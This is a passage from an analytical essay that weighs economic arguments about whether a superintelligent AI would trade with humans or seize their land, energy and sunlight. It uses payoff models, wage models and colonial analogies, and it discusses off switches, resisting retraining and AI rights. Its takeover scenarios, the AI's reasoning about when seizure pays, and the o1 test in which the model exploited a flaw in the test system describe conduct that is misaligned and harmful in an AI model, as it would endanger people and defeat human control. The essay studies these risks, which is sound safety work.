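Armstrong then asked how low the odds of success would have to be for the AI to give up on seizure. If the person can make 100 videos a day and the world will last only one day, he thought the AI would try even with one chance in 50,000. That figure leaves out the trade the AI would lose. Trading for 100 videos saves it 1,000 joules, and the person's energy for the day is a million joules. By the decision rule, if the AI would lose nothing else by trying, an attempt is worthwhile only if it has better than one chance in 1,000. Those are still terrible odds, so Armstrong's point holds. His example is much more sensitive to the energy an attempt uses. If an attempt used 500,000 joules, the AI would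 need slightly better than an even chance.

Armstrong added a note on why countries don't treat one another this way. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone by such a margin. Most of what an invader could gain lies in the other country's people and infrastructure, and it takes time and effort to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. War would also damage the invader, and its leaders would have to persuade their own public to fight. An AI that could build its own workers and factories would face few of these restraints.

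### Better partners than people

On Banda, the Dutch company replaced the islanders with enslaved growers. An AI might be able to build replacements for humans. The trade argument compares dealing with humans to not dealing with them, which leaves out the option of removing them and using the same resources to build a better partner. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post by Nate Soares, argues that a capable enough AI would reuse the atoms in people's bodies this way. Soares suggests that people keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn the same material into something more useful.

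He also gave a motive for removing humans that is unconnected with trade. People who have built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first, and the first might find it easier to remove humans than to watch them forever.

Horses are the usual precedent. The economic historian Gregory Clark counted 3.25 million working horses in Britain in 1901, their peak, and fewer than two million in 1924, after engines had taken over much of the hauling and ploughing. He wrote that horses could have stayed employed at some wage, but it would have been too low to pay for their feed. The number of horses in Europe has fallen by about 90% since 1890, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*. People keep many of the remaining horses for pleasure.

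But horses could never choose whether to trade, as Portugal could in Ricardo's example. They owned no pasture and couldn't refuse to work, so comparative advantage could not have protected them even before engines could do their work. People own things, and they can vote and fight. These differences matter, but they come from law and strength rather than from the gains from trade.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

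The size of the solar system also doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would spare the Earth. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth...* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2024) points out that the Earth blocks about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to leave a gap of that size to keep the Earth lit. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and he wouldn't necessarily give a stranger $77 just because he could easily afford to.

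To trade for the sunlight, people would have to produce more of what a superintelligence values from a given amount of sunlight than it could produce itself. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if they could. He compared the trade to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. The cookie might be worth more than that to Arnault, but he won't pay $77 if he can get one for less elsewhere.

He then turned to colonial history, writing that Ricardo's law doesn't imply that Europe could become richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." Taken literally, this is wrong about trade, since many Europeans did grow richer by it. His argument needs only the narrower claim that taking the land could be more profitable still. Outsiders came to expect this on the prairies of the Hudson's Bay Company's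 territory, but not in its northern forest.

Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one superintelligence that wants all the sunlight it can get. He gave a commercial reason to expect this. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and they train it to keep going when a problem is hard. An easygoing AI might also find it easiest to build a harder-working one to serve it.

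His example was a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found another flaw in the test system, used it to start the program and read the secret it was looking for. The model was persistent, but it was finishing a task that people had set. The test is therefore much weaker evidence than the argument from commercial pressure about what a superintelligence would do with the Sun.

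### An argument about a website

In late 2025 Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built a website to illustrate comparative advantage. It divides work between ten humans and ten AIs, and shows that total output is highest when the humans do some of the work, even if the AIs are far better at everything. In one case the AIs do research while the humans make furniture by hand and offer therapy.

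Simon Lermen criticised the site on LessWrong. He took Krier to be suggesting that comparative advantage would keep people in work even alongside superintelligence. His best economic objection was that the number of AIs isn't fixed at ten. Companies can keep building chips and running more copies, so the more productive side keeps growing.

Readers disputed Lermen's account of what Krier had claimed. One pointed out that Krier's announcement was about AGI, and Lermen replied that the website also had a section on superintelligence. Krier corrected how Lermen had described him, including his job. Lermen then changed the job description and added that Krier had told him he didn't believe comparative advantage alone would make AI turn out well. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Krier had said much the same under his own announcement, accepting that human flourishing would depend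 on other mechanisms. The essay concluded that Lermen had argued against a position nobody held.

The essay also suggested that people in these debates usually disagree more about what AI will be able to do, and at what cost, than about economics. If AI becomes cheap and capable enough at every task, the price of human work must fall towards zero. Its author later discussed this with Krier. *If it can be done by AI, it probably will be*, by the same author, presents a labour-market model in which users choose how capable AI becomes and how fast employers adopt it.

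Krier's website shows who should do which job, but not what the humans would earn or whether anyone would rather have their land. Human work could have a price above zero and still not pay enough to buy food. Even if it did, it could be worth less than what an AI could make with the same land.

### Why human work might keep a price

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo gives the most careful argument for expecting human work to keep some value. He models a world where AGI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. In the model, a worker can earn no more in the long run than it would cost to have AI do the same job.

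Suppose replacing an accountant would tie up a thousandth of a data centre that earns $50 million a year. The accountant can then earn up to $50,000 a year, because hiring a person frees computing power that could earn that much elsewhere. The wage stays above zero as long as computing power has other uses. But if a better program needs only a tenth of the computing power, the most the accountant can earn falls to $5,000.

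Restrepo also explains why the AIs wouldn't leave some essential jobs to people, even though Ricardo's example might suggest they would. If only people grew food, for instance, the food supply would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, and that would hold back the rest of the economy. So AI eventually does every job that growth depends on, even if people go on doing some of the same work. People may keep other jobs to themselves, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, but the cost of computing limits their pay there too.

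As computing power grows, nearly all income goes to whoever owns it. Restrepo cites an estimate that the economy could eventually perform 10⁵⁴ operations a second. If each human brain performs 10¹⁸, the top of the range he gives, eight billion people together perform less than 10²⁸.

Even so, in Restrepo's model total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as they had before. The same fallback protected England and Portugal. But Restrepo recognises that if production also needs something scarce, such as land or energy, people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He doesn't expect this to hurt people much, partly because AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that people also own the land, so they would collect the higher rents. However, they would collect those rents only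 as long as they could keep the land.

### When wages don't buy food

Land is central to Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Matthew Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output.

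With *a* at 0.6, *b* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.1, the wage falls to about 16% of its old level if AGI makes the supply of labour 100 times larger and nothing else changes. If capital also grows 100 times larger, the wage falls only to about 63%. It still falls because the amount of land hasn't grown. Technology would then have to raise output by about 58% to bring the wage back.

Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy will pull wages down.

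When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and labour becomes scarce again. AGI removes this floor. If running an AGI costs less than feeding a person, its owners can keep adding more AGIs even after wages fall too low for people to live on. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. The 20-year figure depends mainly on whether AGIs multiply faster than railways, factories and other slow-growing capital, and on whether innovation offsets the effect on wages, not on the limits of physics.

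Barnett does not predict that people will starve, since they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and argue that full automation will probably make most people much better off even as their wages collapse, because people also earn money from investments. *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives a more optimistic view of work and also predicts that people will control the wealth AI creates. In a discussion of it on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat, and another replied that he knew of nobody who disputed this as a matter of mathematics.

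Wages are therefore a poor guide to whether people would be safe, which depends more on whether their property is secure. Suppose a family earns 10 a year from work, spends 20 on food, and owns land that AI companies would rent for 100. Its wages won't cover its food, but it can live very well on the rent as long as its property is secure. Now suppose the family's work is worth 50 a year. It could live comfortably on its wages, but an AI able to take the land cheaply would gain 100 a year by doing so, more than the 50 it would gain by leaving the family there and having them work for nothing.

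### How replaceable people are now

METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' relevant experience.

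METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, so an AI with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily take over any two hours of somebody's job. Most people's work also involves their hands. Still, AI can now do a growing part of the work of software engineers, who were expensive and hard to find only a few years ago.

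The supply of computing power also still matters. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the strongest models. An agent that never sleeps works about four times as many hours as a full-time worker, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 720 million people. The world has more than three billion workers. Smith's argument therefore has some force for now, because using AI for one job still means not using it for another. But Epoch AI also estimates that the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models.

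### What people take up

Human bodies contain very little that an AI could want. Eight billion people weighing 50 kilograms each come to 400 million tonnes, which would fit in a cube about 740 metres on a side. Yudkowsky notes that each body runs on about 100 watts, which adds up to 800 gigawatts for everyone. The Earth receives about 200,000 times as much power from sunlight.

Plants and animals hold more energy, but an AI could burn them only once, while sunlight would keep arriving. Soares recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of living things gives about as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in ten days.

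People also need far more than their bodies use directly. Worldwide, the average person uses about 2,400 watts of fuel and electricity. Feeding everyone takes about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or 2,000 square metres per person, plus roughly twice that area of pasture. An AI that wanted to expand on Earth would gain much more from the fields and power stations than from the people themselves.

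### Could the power do more work without the person?

We can make a rough comparison between a person's work and the work an AI could do with the same energy. It takes five assumptions:

- A data centre performs 10¹² operations a second for every watt it uses. This is a round figure, close to the rated speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 16-bit precision with some allowance for cooling.
- Matching a person's work takes as much computation as the brain performs. Restrepo gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second.
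- The AI works all 168 hours of the week, and the person works 40.
- Solar panels turn 20% of the sunlight into electricity, and cropland receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night.
- Chips, panels and robots are free, and the AI can use fuel as efficiently as it uses electricity.

A body's 100 watts would then run 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hundredth of the low estimate for a brain. Since the AI works about four times as long as a person, it would do about 4% of one person's work. Solar panels on one person's share of cropland would supply 80,000 watts, 800 times as much power as the body. The table gives the number of full-time workers an AI could match with each source of power, and includes a column for software that needs only a hundredth of the computation in the low brain estimate.

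| Power the AI takes over | Job needs 10¹⁴ | Job needs 10¹⁶ | Job needs 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's 100 watts | 4.2 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Fuel and electricity, 2,400 watts | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cropland under solar panels, 80,000 watts | 3,400 | 34 | 0.3 |

If we count only the energy the body uses, the brain is between 100 and 10,000 times as efficient as the chips across the two brain estimates. Barnett expects AGIs to do more work per unit of energy than people, even if their hardware is no more efficient than biology, because they don't tire or lose concentration. On these figures, today's hardware is still far from matching biology's efficiency.

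But a person's 100 watts must come from food, which takes cropland to grow. When the comparison includes that land, the AI does the work of 34 people on the low brain estimate. On the high estimate it does only a third of one person's work, but chips three times as efficient would close the gap.

The greatest uncertainty is how much computation a job takes. An AI doesn't have to copy a brain to write software or keep accounts, just as a pocket calculator doesn't have to copy one to do long division. If software can do the job with 10¹⁴ operations a second, the AI uses less power than even the body's 100 watts. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Energy use may not fall as fast as price, but on the low estimate of the brain's computation, a 24-fold fall in the energy each job needs would bring the AI's energy use down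 to the body's.

The comparison ignores the cost of the machines, which makes AI look better than it is, especially for manual work, which needs robots. It also uses a full-time worker, which makes people look better than they are, since children and retired people need food too. People may also have abilities that extra computation can't easily replace. The reading list for Deming's podcast includes an estimate that people learn from between thousands and a million times fewer examples than AI models do. The comparison matters only if the AI is short of power or land. If an empty desert were available, the AI could put its solar panels there and leave the farms alone, at least until the desert was full.

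### How much would it gain?

A superintelligence that could use the whole Sun would gain very little by also taking the Earth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in reply to Soares, guessing that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Yudkowsky's figure for sunlight falls within that range. Keeping the planet livable might delay the AI's expansion, but Christiano thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

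He argued that with so little at stake, even a slight preference about whether people live or die would outweigh the resources. A trillionth of what humanity has to spend is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods they don't believe in. Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what an AI would do if it didn't care about people at all, and that making one care even slightly would be almost as hard as fully aligning AI with human values. Neither of them argued that an AI would keep people alive for their labour. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to be completely indifferent to people.

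Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people, most likely through a war between AIs. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but an AI that got a few days ahead of its rivals might end up with a much larger share of everything. That would give it a strong reason to seize whatever was closest, including the farmland and power stations that people depend on.

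## What could make trade the better choice for a powerful AI?

A superintelligence with a reason to seize farmland and power stations might still leave them alone if taking them required too many resources, or if the people using them made something it wanted. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that this is more likely than most writers on AI safety think. He accepts the pessimists' assumptions that the AI is stronger than people, wants resources and cares nothing for human welfare. In his example, the AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He takes away people's protections one by one and asks each time whether the AI would steal everything.

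### Punishment and flight

At first people can still punish theft, by fining the AI or cutting off its electricity, computing power or internet access. Suppose the AI gains 6 by buying zinc and 10 by stealing it, but loses 5 if people punish the theft. It will buy if it expects punishment. But people will punish theft only if they lose less by doing so than by putting up with it. If they lose 3 from each theft and would lose 8 by shutting the AI down, they will put up with the theft.

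Thompson compares this to how societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would take too many resources. The comparison seems too reassuring, because an AI could take a great deal in small amounts, each too small to be worth fighting over. The United States acquired much of its territory through hundreds of separate agreements, and a Native nation deciding whether to resist one of them had to weigh a war against losing a single tract of land.

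Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it steals everything, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. An AI that expects this will take less to keep them from moving it. For a similar reason, hunters around Hudson Bay got better prices when French traders were within reach.

The threat to leave fails if the rivals agree not to compete, as Thompson recognises. It also fails if the AI wants something that people can't take with them. They can take their tools and skills, but not their land. Georgia's settlers wanted the Cherokee to go, so threatening to leave would not have helped the Cherokee.

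### A ruler with a stake in the harvest

In Thompson's third case, people face one all-powerful AI and have nowhere to go. He argues that it would tax them instead of robbing them, because it would have an encompassing interest in what they produce. Mancur Olson made this argument about bandits. A bandit who passes through a village only once has no reason to leave anything behind. But if he settles there and keeps other bandits out, he does better by taking a regular share, because he would lose next year's harvest if he took everything this year.

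Suppose the village produces 100 when nobody taxes it, and output falls by 1 for every percentage point of tax. A tax of 80% brings in only 16, because the villagers produce 20. A tax of 50% brings in 25, the most the bandit can get. He would also pay for an irrigation ditch if it raised the harvest by more than twice its cost, since he collects half of the increase. The villagers keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without him, but they are alive and have some reason to work.

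In Thompson's model, *S* is what the AI gets by stealing everything in the first year. After that, people have less reason to produce, so the AI can steal only a smaller amount, *s*, each year. *T*, which stood for the value of trade in the decision rule, is now the yearly tax the AI could collect instead of stealing. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience. It is what one unit of next year's income is worth to the AI today.

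Taxing forever is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that taxing is at least as good when

*T* ≥ *S*(1 − δ) + δ*s*

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, the threshold is 6/9, or about 0.67. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 gets 80 by taxing and 29 by stealing. An AI with a factor of 0.5 gets 8 by taxing and 11 by stealing.

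Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But even a long-lived AI will steal if it can invest what it takes and double it within a year, because 1 today is then as good as 2 next year, which makes its discount factor 0.5. In this example, any return above 50% a year has the same effect unless the tax grows too. An AI that expects a rival to displace it soon also has reason to hurry, as the rubber companies in the Congo did before plantation rubber arrived.

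An encompassing interest also gives a ruler more reason to preserve a population as a whole than to protect each person in it, as the famine in Bengal showed. Thompson accepts that the AI he describes might be a slave owner, but argues that it would still provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. By the same reasoning, it would have no motive to feed people too old or ill to produce anything.

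### What if it wants the land?

In Thompson's model, the yearly yield after theft is small because the zinc has to come from people. He explains in a footnote that people would have a comparative advantage in zinc because the AI would rather use its processing power for harder problems, such as interstellar engineering. The AI could then tax the zinc people produce.

Land, sunlight and matter are different because they remain useful after the people have gone, as the Canadian prairies did. Thompson doesn't apply his condition to them, but suppose the AI can use what it seizes, so that the yearly yield after theft rises from 1 to 5 while the first haul and the tax stay the same. The threshold becomes 6/5, or 1.2, which can't be reached because a discount factor can't exceed 1.

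| Yearly yield after seizure | Discount factor needed for taxing | Highest discount rate at which taxing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 17% |
| 4 | 1 | None |
| 5 | 1.2 | None |

Taxing the people who live on a resource can't be the AI's better choice once the resource alone would yield as much each year as the tax. Thompson excludes this case by assuming that the tax is always larger than the later yield. He concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient. But the test on land shows that a patient AI could also cause that outcome.

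Patience can even make seizure more attractive. Covering farmland with solar panels takes time, so suppose that seizure brings in only 3 in the first year, less than the tax of 4, and 5 in each later year. The AI does better by taxing if its discount factor is below 0.5 and by seizing if it is above 0.5. Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the short term, because such AIs would have less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire by encouraging them to grab what they can. He is right about goods that people have to keep producing, but in this example the short-sighted AI is safer.

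### Goods that don't exist yet

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people, so the prospect of future taxes can't restrain it. People protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, and they offer to make more if the AI pays first. Thompson adapts the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

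Suppose an AI could pay people in advance for goods that would be worth 6 to it if it had them now, or ignore those people and gain 5 by doing something else. Because it has to wait for the goods, it will pay only if the delay reduces their value by no more than a sixth. Robbing the people would gain it less than ignoring them, because they own almost nothing. They deliver the goods because otherwise the AI would come back and take what little they have.

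All this assumes the AI wants something people have yet to make. People living at subsistence still occupy land and use fuel, and an AI can take those straight away. If the land and fuel were worth 20 to it, an offer of future zinc worth 6 wouldn't persuade it to trade instead.

For trade to be the better choice, the AI must also be unable to force people to work. Leopold's officials in the Congo wanted rubber that villagers had not yet gathered, and they took hostages to make them gather it instead of paying in advance.

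Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, perhaps through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way to do so as the harm got worse. But however hard they try, they may have nothing that such an AI would accept.

### An AI that can't trust its own agents

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) gives a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on what people produce. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, imagines an economy in which the stronger party takes whatever it likes from the weaker. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would then have a reason to become the strongest. Gans assumes it can do so only by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power.

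The second AI would soon be stronger than the first and could take its resources too. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same problem people faced when they built it, so it does better to leave the second AI switched off. It can still switch on AIs that do research, because they have no power to take anything from it. It gets its metal by voluntary trade, and people are no worse off than before.

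One objection is that the paperclip AI could give its agent the goal of serving it. Gans answers that the agent might never be certain it had enough power to do this, and would then keep gathering more, using up resources the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. This is plausible if AIs are as bad at setting each other's goals as people are at setting AIs' goals. A superintelligence might be much better at it, and the better it became, the less reason it would have to avoid creating such an agent.

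Gans leaves open another objection, that an AI might be able to improve itself without creating a separate agent, while keeping its original goal. In that case, his argument gives it no reason to stop short of taking everything. Thompson sets the problem aside by assuming that a superintelligence can control any agents it creates. People could also remove the paperclip AI's dilemma by building it to be powerful from the start, for instance as a weapon.

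### Contracts with machines

Gans expects some AIs to restrain themselves whatever the law is. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law has to change first. They point out that an AI is now the property of the company that made it. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals can switch it off or retrain it. A capable AI therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to strike first.

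In their model of this conflict, the first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A law against switching AIs off would not help much either. It burdens people without benefiting them, so an AI would expect them to repeal it.

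Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might then invent a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce deals of that size, and both sides gain from each one. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals would give each side more than the 5,000 it could gain from a successful surprise attack.

This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed, but the deals must also come fast enough. At a discount rate of 5%, 5,000 today is worth as much as 250 a year forever, so the AI prefers trade only if it can make at least about 84 deals a year. If it can make only 50, trade is worth less than taking, however many years it continues.

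The model also leaves out anything earned after somebody attacks. Suppose the AI could use what it had seized to earn 4 in the time each deal takes. It would start 5,000 ahead, and its lead would keep growing.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources alone would end once each resource had gone to whoever valued it most. After that, people would be safe only if their work was still worth buying, which depends on what the AI is short of. In their example, an AI wants to find prime numbers but doesn't have enough chips. People can live without advanced chips, so the AI gains by paying them to maintain its servers while its own chips do mathematics. But people need energy, so an AI short of it would have reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

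They suggest that a very capable AI might solve an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. That might work, but the AI could then run more chips, which would need more power, so the shortage could return. The new factories and reactors would also need land.

Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between them today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither study is much evidence about a party that can do the other's work more cheaply itself. Waikato's farmers had fed Auckland for years, but the government still invaded once it had other sources of food.

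Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side has to trust the other. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should keep the peace only if it thinks people are at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal rights would help by showing AIs that people intend to trade.

### Ants and mosquitoes

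People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. One answer is that we would if we could talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes or chase pests off crops. A colony of a million eats about two kilograms of food a day, so we could pay it with a few dollars' worth of sugar. But we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay for it, whereas an AI could easily tell us.

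Similarly, people could offer mosquitoes stored animal blood in exchange for not biting. The mosquitoes would have a steady supply of food, and people would be free of malaria. The deal is impossible because nobody can make an agreement with a mosquito, and that would still be true if people were weaker.

This is a good reply to the claim that a large enough difference in power always rules out trade, but it doesn't show that the stronger side would choose to trade. Colonial powers could talk to the people whose land they took, and the Cherokee even published a newspaper. Communication lets the stronger side make threats as well as offers.

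The mosquito deal also depends on mosquitoes being hard to kill. If wiping them out in some district would cost $20 million and paying them in blood would cost $5 million, paying them is cheaper. If a new poison cuts the cost of killing them to $1 million, killing them becomes the better choice, unless people want the mosquitoes around for some other reason. People can already communicate with dogs and horses to some extent, but they mostly own these animals and breed them to be more useful rather than trade with them.

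### How cheaply an AI could spare people

People might survive without being useful if an AI lost almost nothing by leaving them alone. A superintelligence able to use all the Sun's light would lose only a tiny fraction of it by leaving the Earth its share, and Christiano argued that even slight concern for people could outweigh that loss. But an AI with no concern for people would take the extra sunlight, however little it was, unless taking it required more effort than it was worth.

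An AI that cares slightly about people might also keep them alive but leave them little. If keeping the Earth habitable takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and it would give up a millionth to keep humanity alive, then sparing the planet is well within what it would give up. But it could keep some people alive with far fewer resources in a small reserve, as Leutwein planned to do with the Herero.

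How much an AI would give up by sparing people also depends on when it has to decide. While it can't leave the Earth, the planet's land and energy are nearly everything it could have. It would give up much less later, once it has spread through the solar system. Human work is probably worth most to it early on, when it has few robots. In between, there may be a period when it no longer needs human work but still wants the Earth, and then neither consideration would give it much reason to spare people.

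### Trading until it is strong enough

A long record of peaceful trade wouldn't prove that an AI preferred trade. In the earlier example, trade with a people is worth 200, their land is worth 1,000 and conquest costs 300. A power with a 30% chance of success expects to gain nothing by attacking, so it trades. If its chance rises to 95%, it expects to gain 650, so it attacks, even though its aims haven't changed. The Dutch company spent years signing contracts on Banda before it sent a force large enough to take the islands.

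Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI could use its new rights to get rich, buy computing power and grow until it no longer needed to fear war or to trade with anyone. They still favour granting the rights, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without them would attack anyway, so at worst the rights would delay the conflict. They recognise that the delay could be disastrous, since people who might have beaten the weaker AI would have no hope against the stronger one. If people expect this, they have reason to attack first, which is the commitment problem again.

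Salib and Goldstein therefore want AIs to have duties as well as rights. The law could forbid them to improve themselves without human oversight, to buy weapons or political influence, or to get better at the tasks that people still do best. AIs might also have to report what they use computing power for. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI to escape control, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. Such penalties can work only if AIs have rights, because otherwise AIs would own nothing that a penalty could take away.

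But a court can take no more from an AI than the AI owns or expects to earn. If that is worth 200 and the chance of catching the AI is 50%, the expected penalty is 100, which won't deter an AI that stands to gain 650. So the duties have to prevent AIs from becoming that strong, and must do so while courts can still punish them. Governments would also have to enforce the duties against companies that profit from more capable AI. Britain's ban on settlement beyond the Appalachians failed because officials couldn't hold back the people who gained by breaking it.

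Another approach is to make an attack less likely to benefit the AI. Salib and Goldstein point out that even an imperfect off switch could be enough. In the example above, a switch that worked more than half the time would make trade the better choice even for an AI otherwise certain to win. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, since this would hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. But these defences would have to keep up with the AI, which might learn to disable the switch or build a chip factory that people couldn't reach.

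Thompson thinks an AI might limit itself, for example by fixing its tax rate in advance, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. Rulers have sometimes given up some discretion for this reason. But people have little reason to trust a ruler's promise unless somebody can punish him for breaking it. Several AIs of similar strength might be able to punish one another for breaking promises. They might also agree to divide the Earth among themselves, as European governments divided much of Africa.

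These safeguards all require people, or other AIs, to remain strong enough to enforce them. If an AI cared about people, that could still protect them once no court or off switch could stop it. But the AI would have to keep caring about people as it improved itself, and any more powerful AI it built would have to care about them too.
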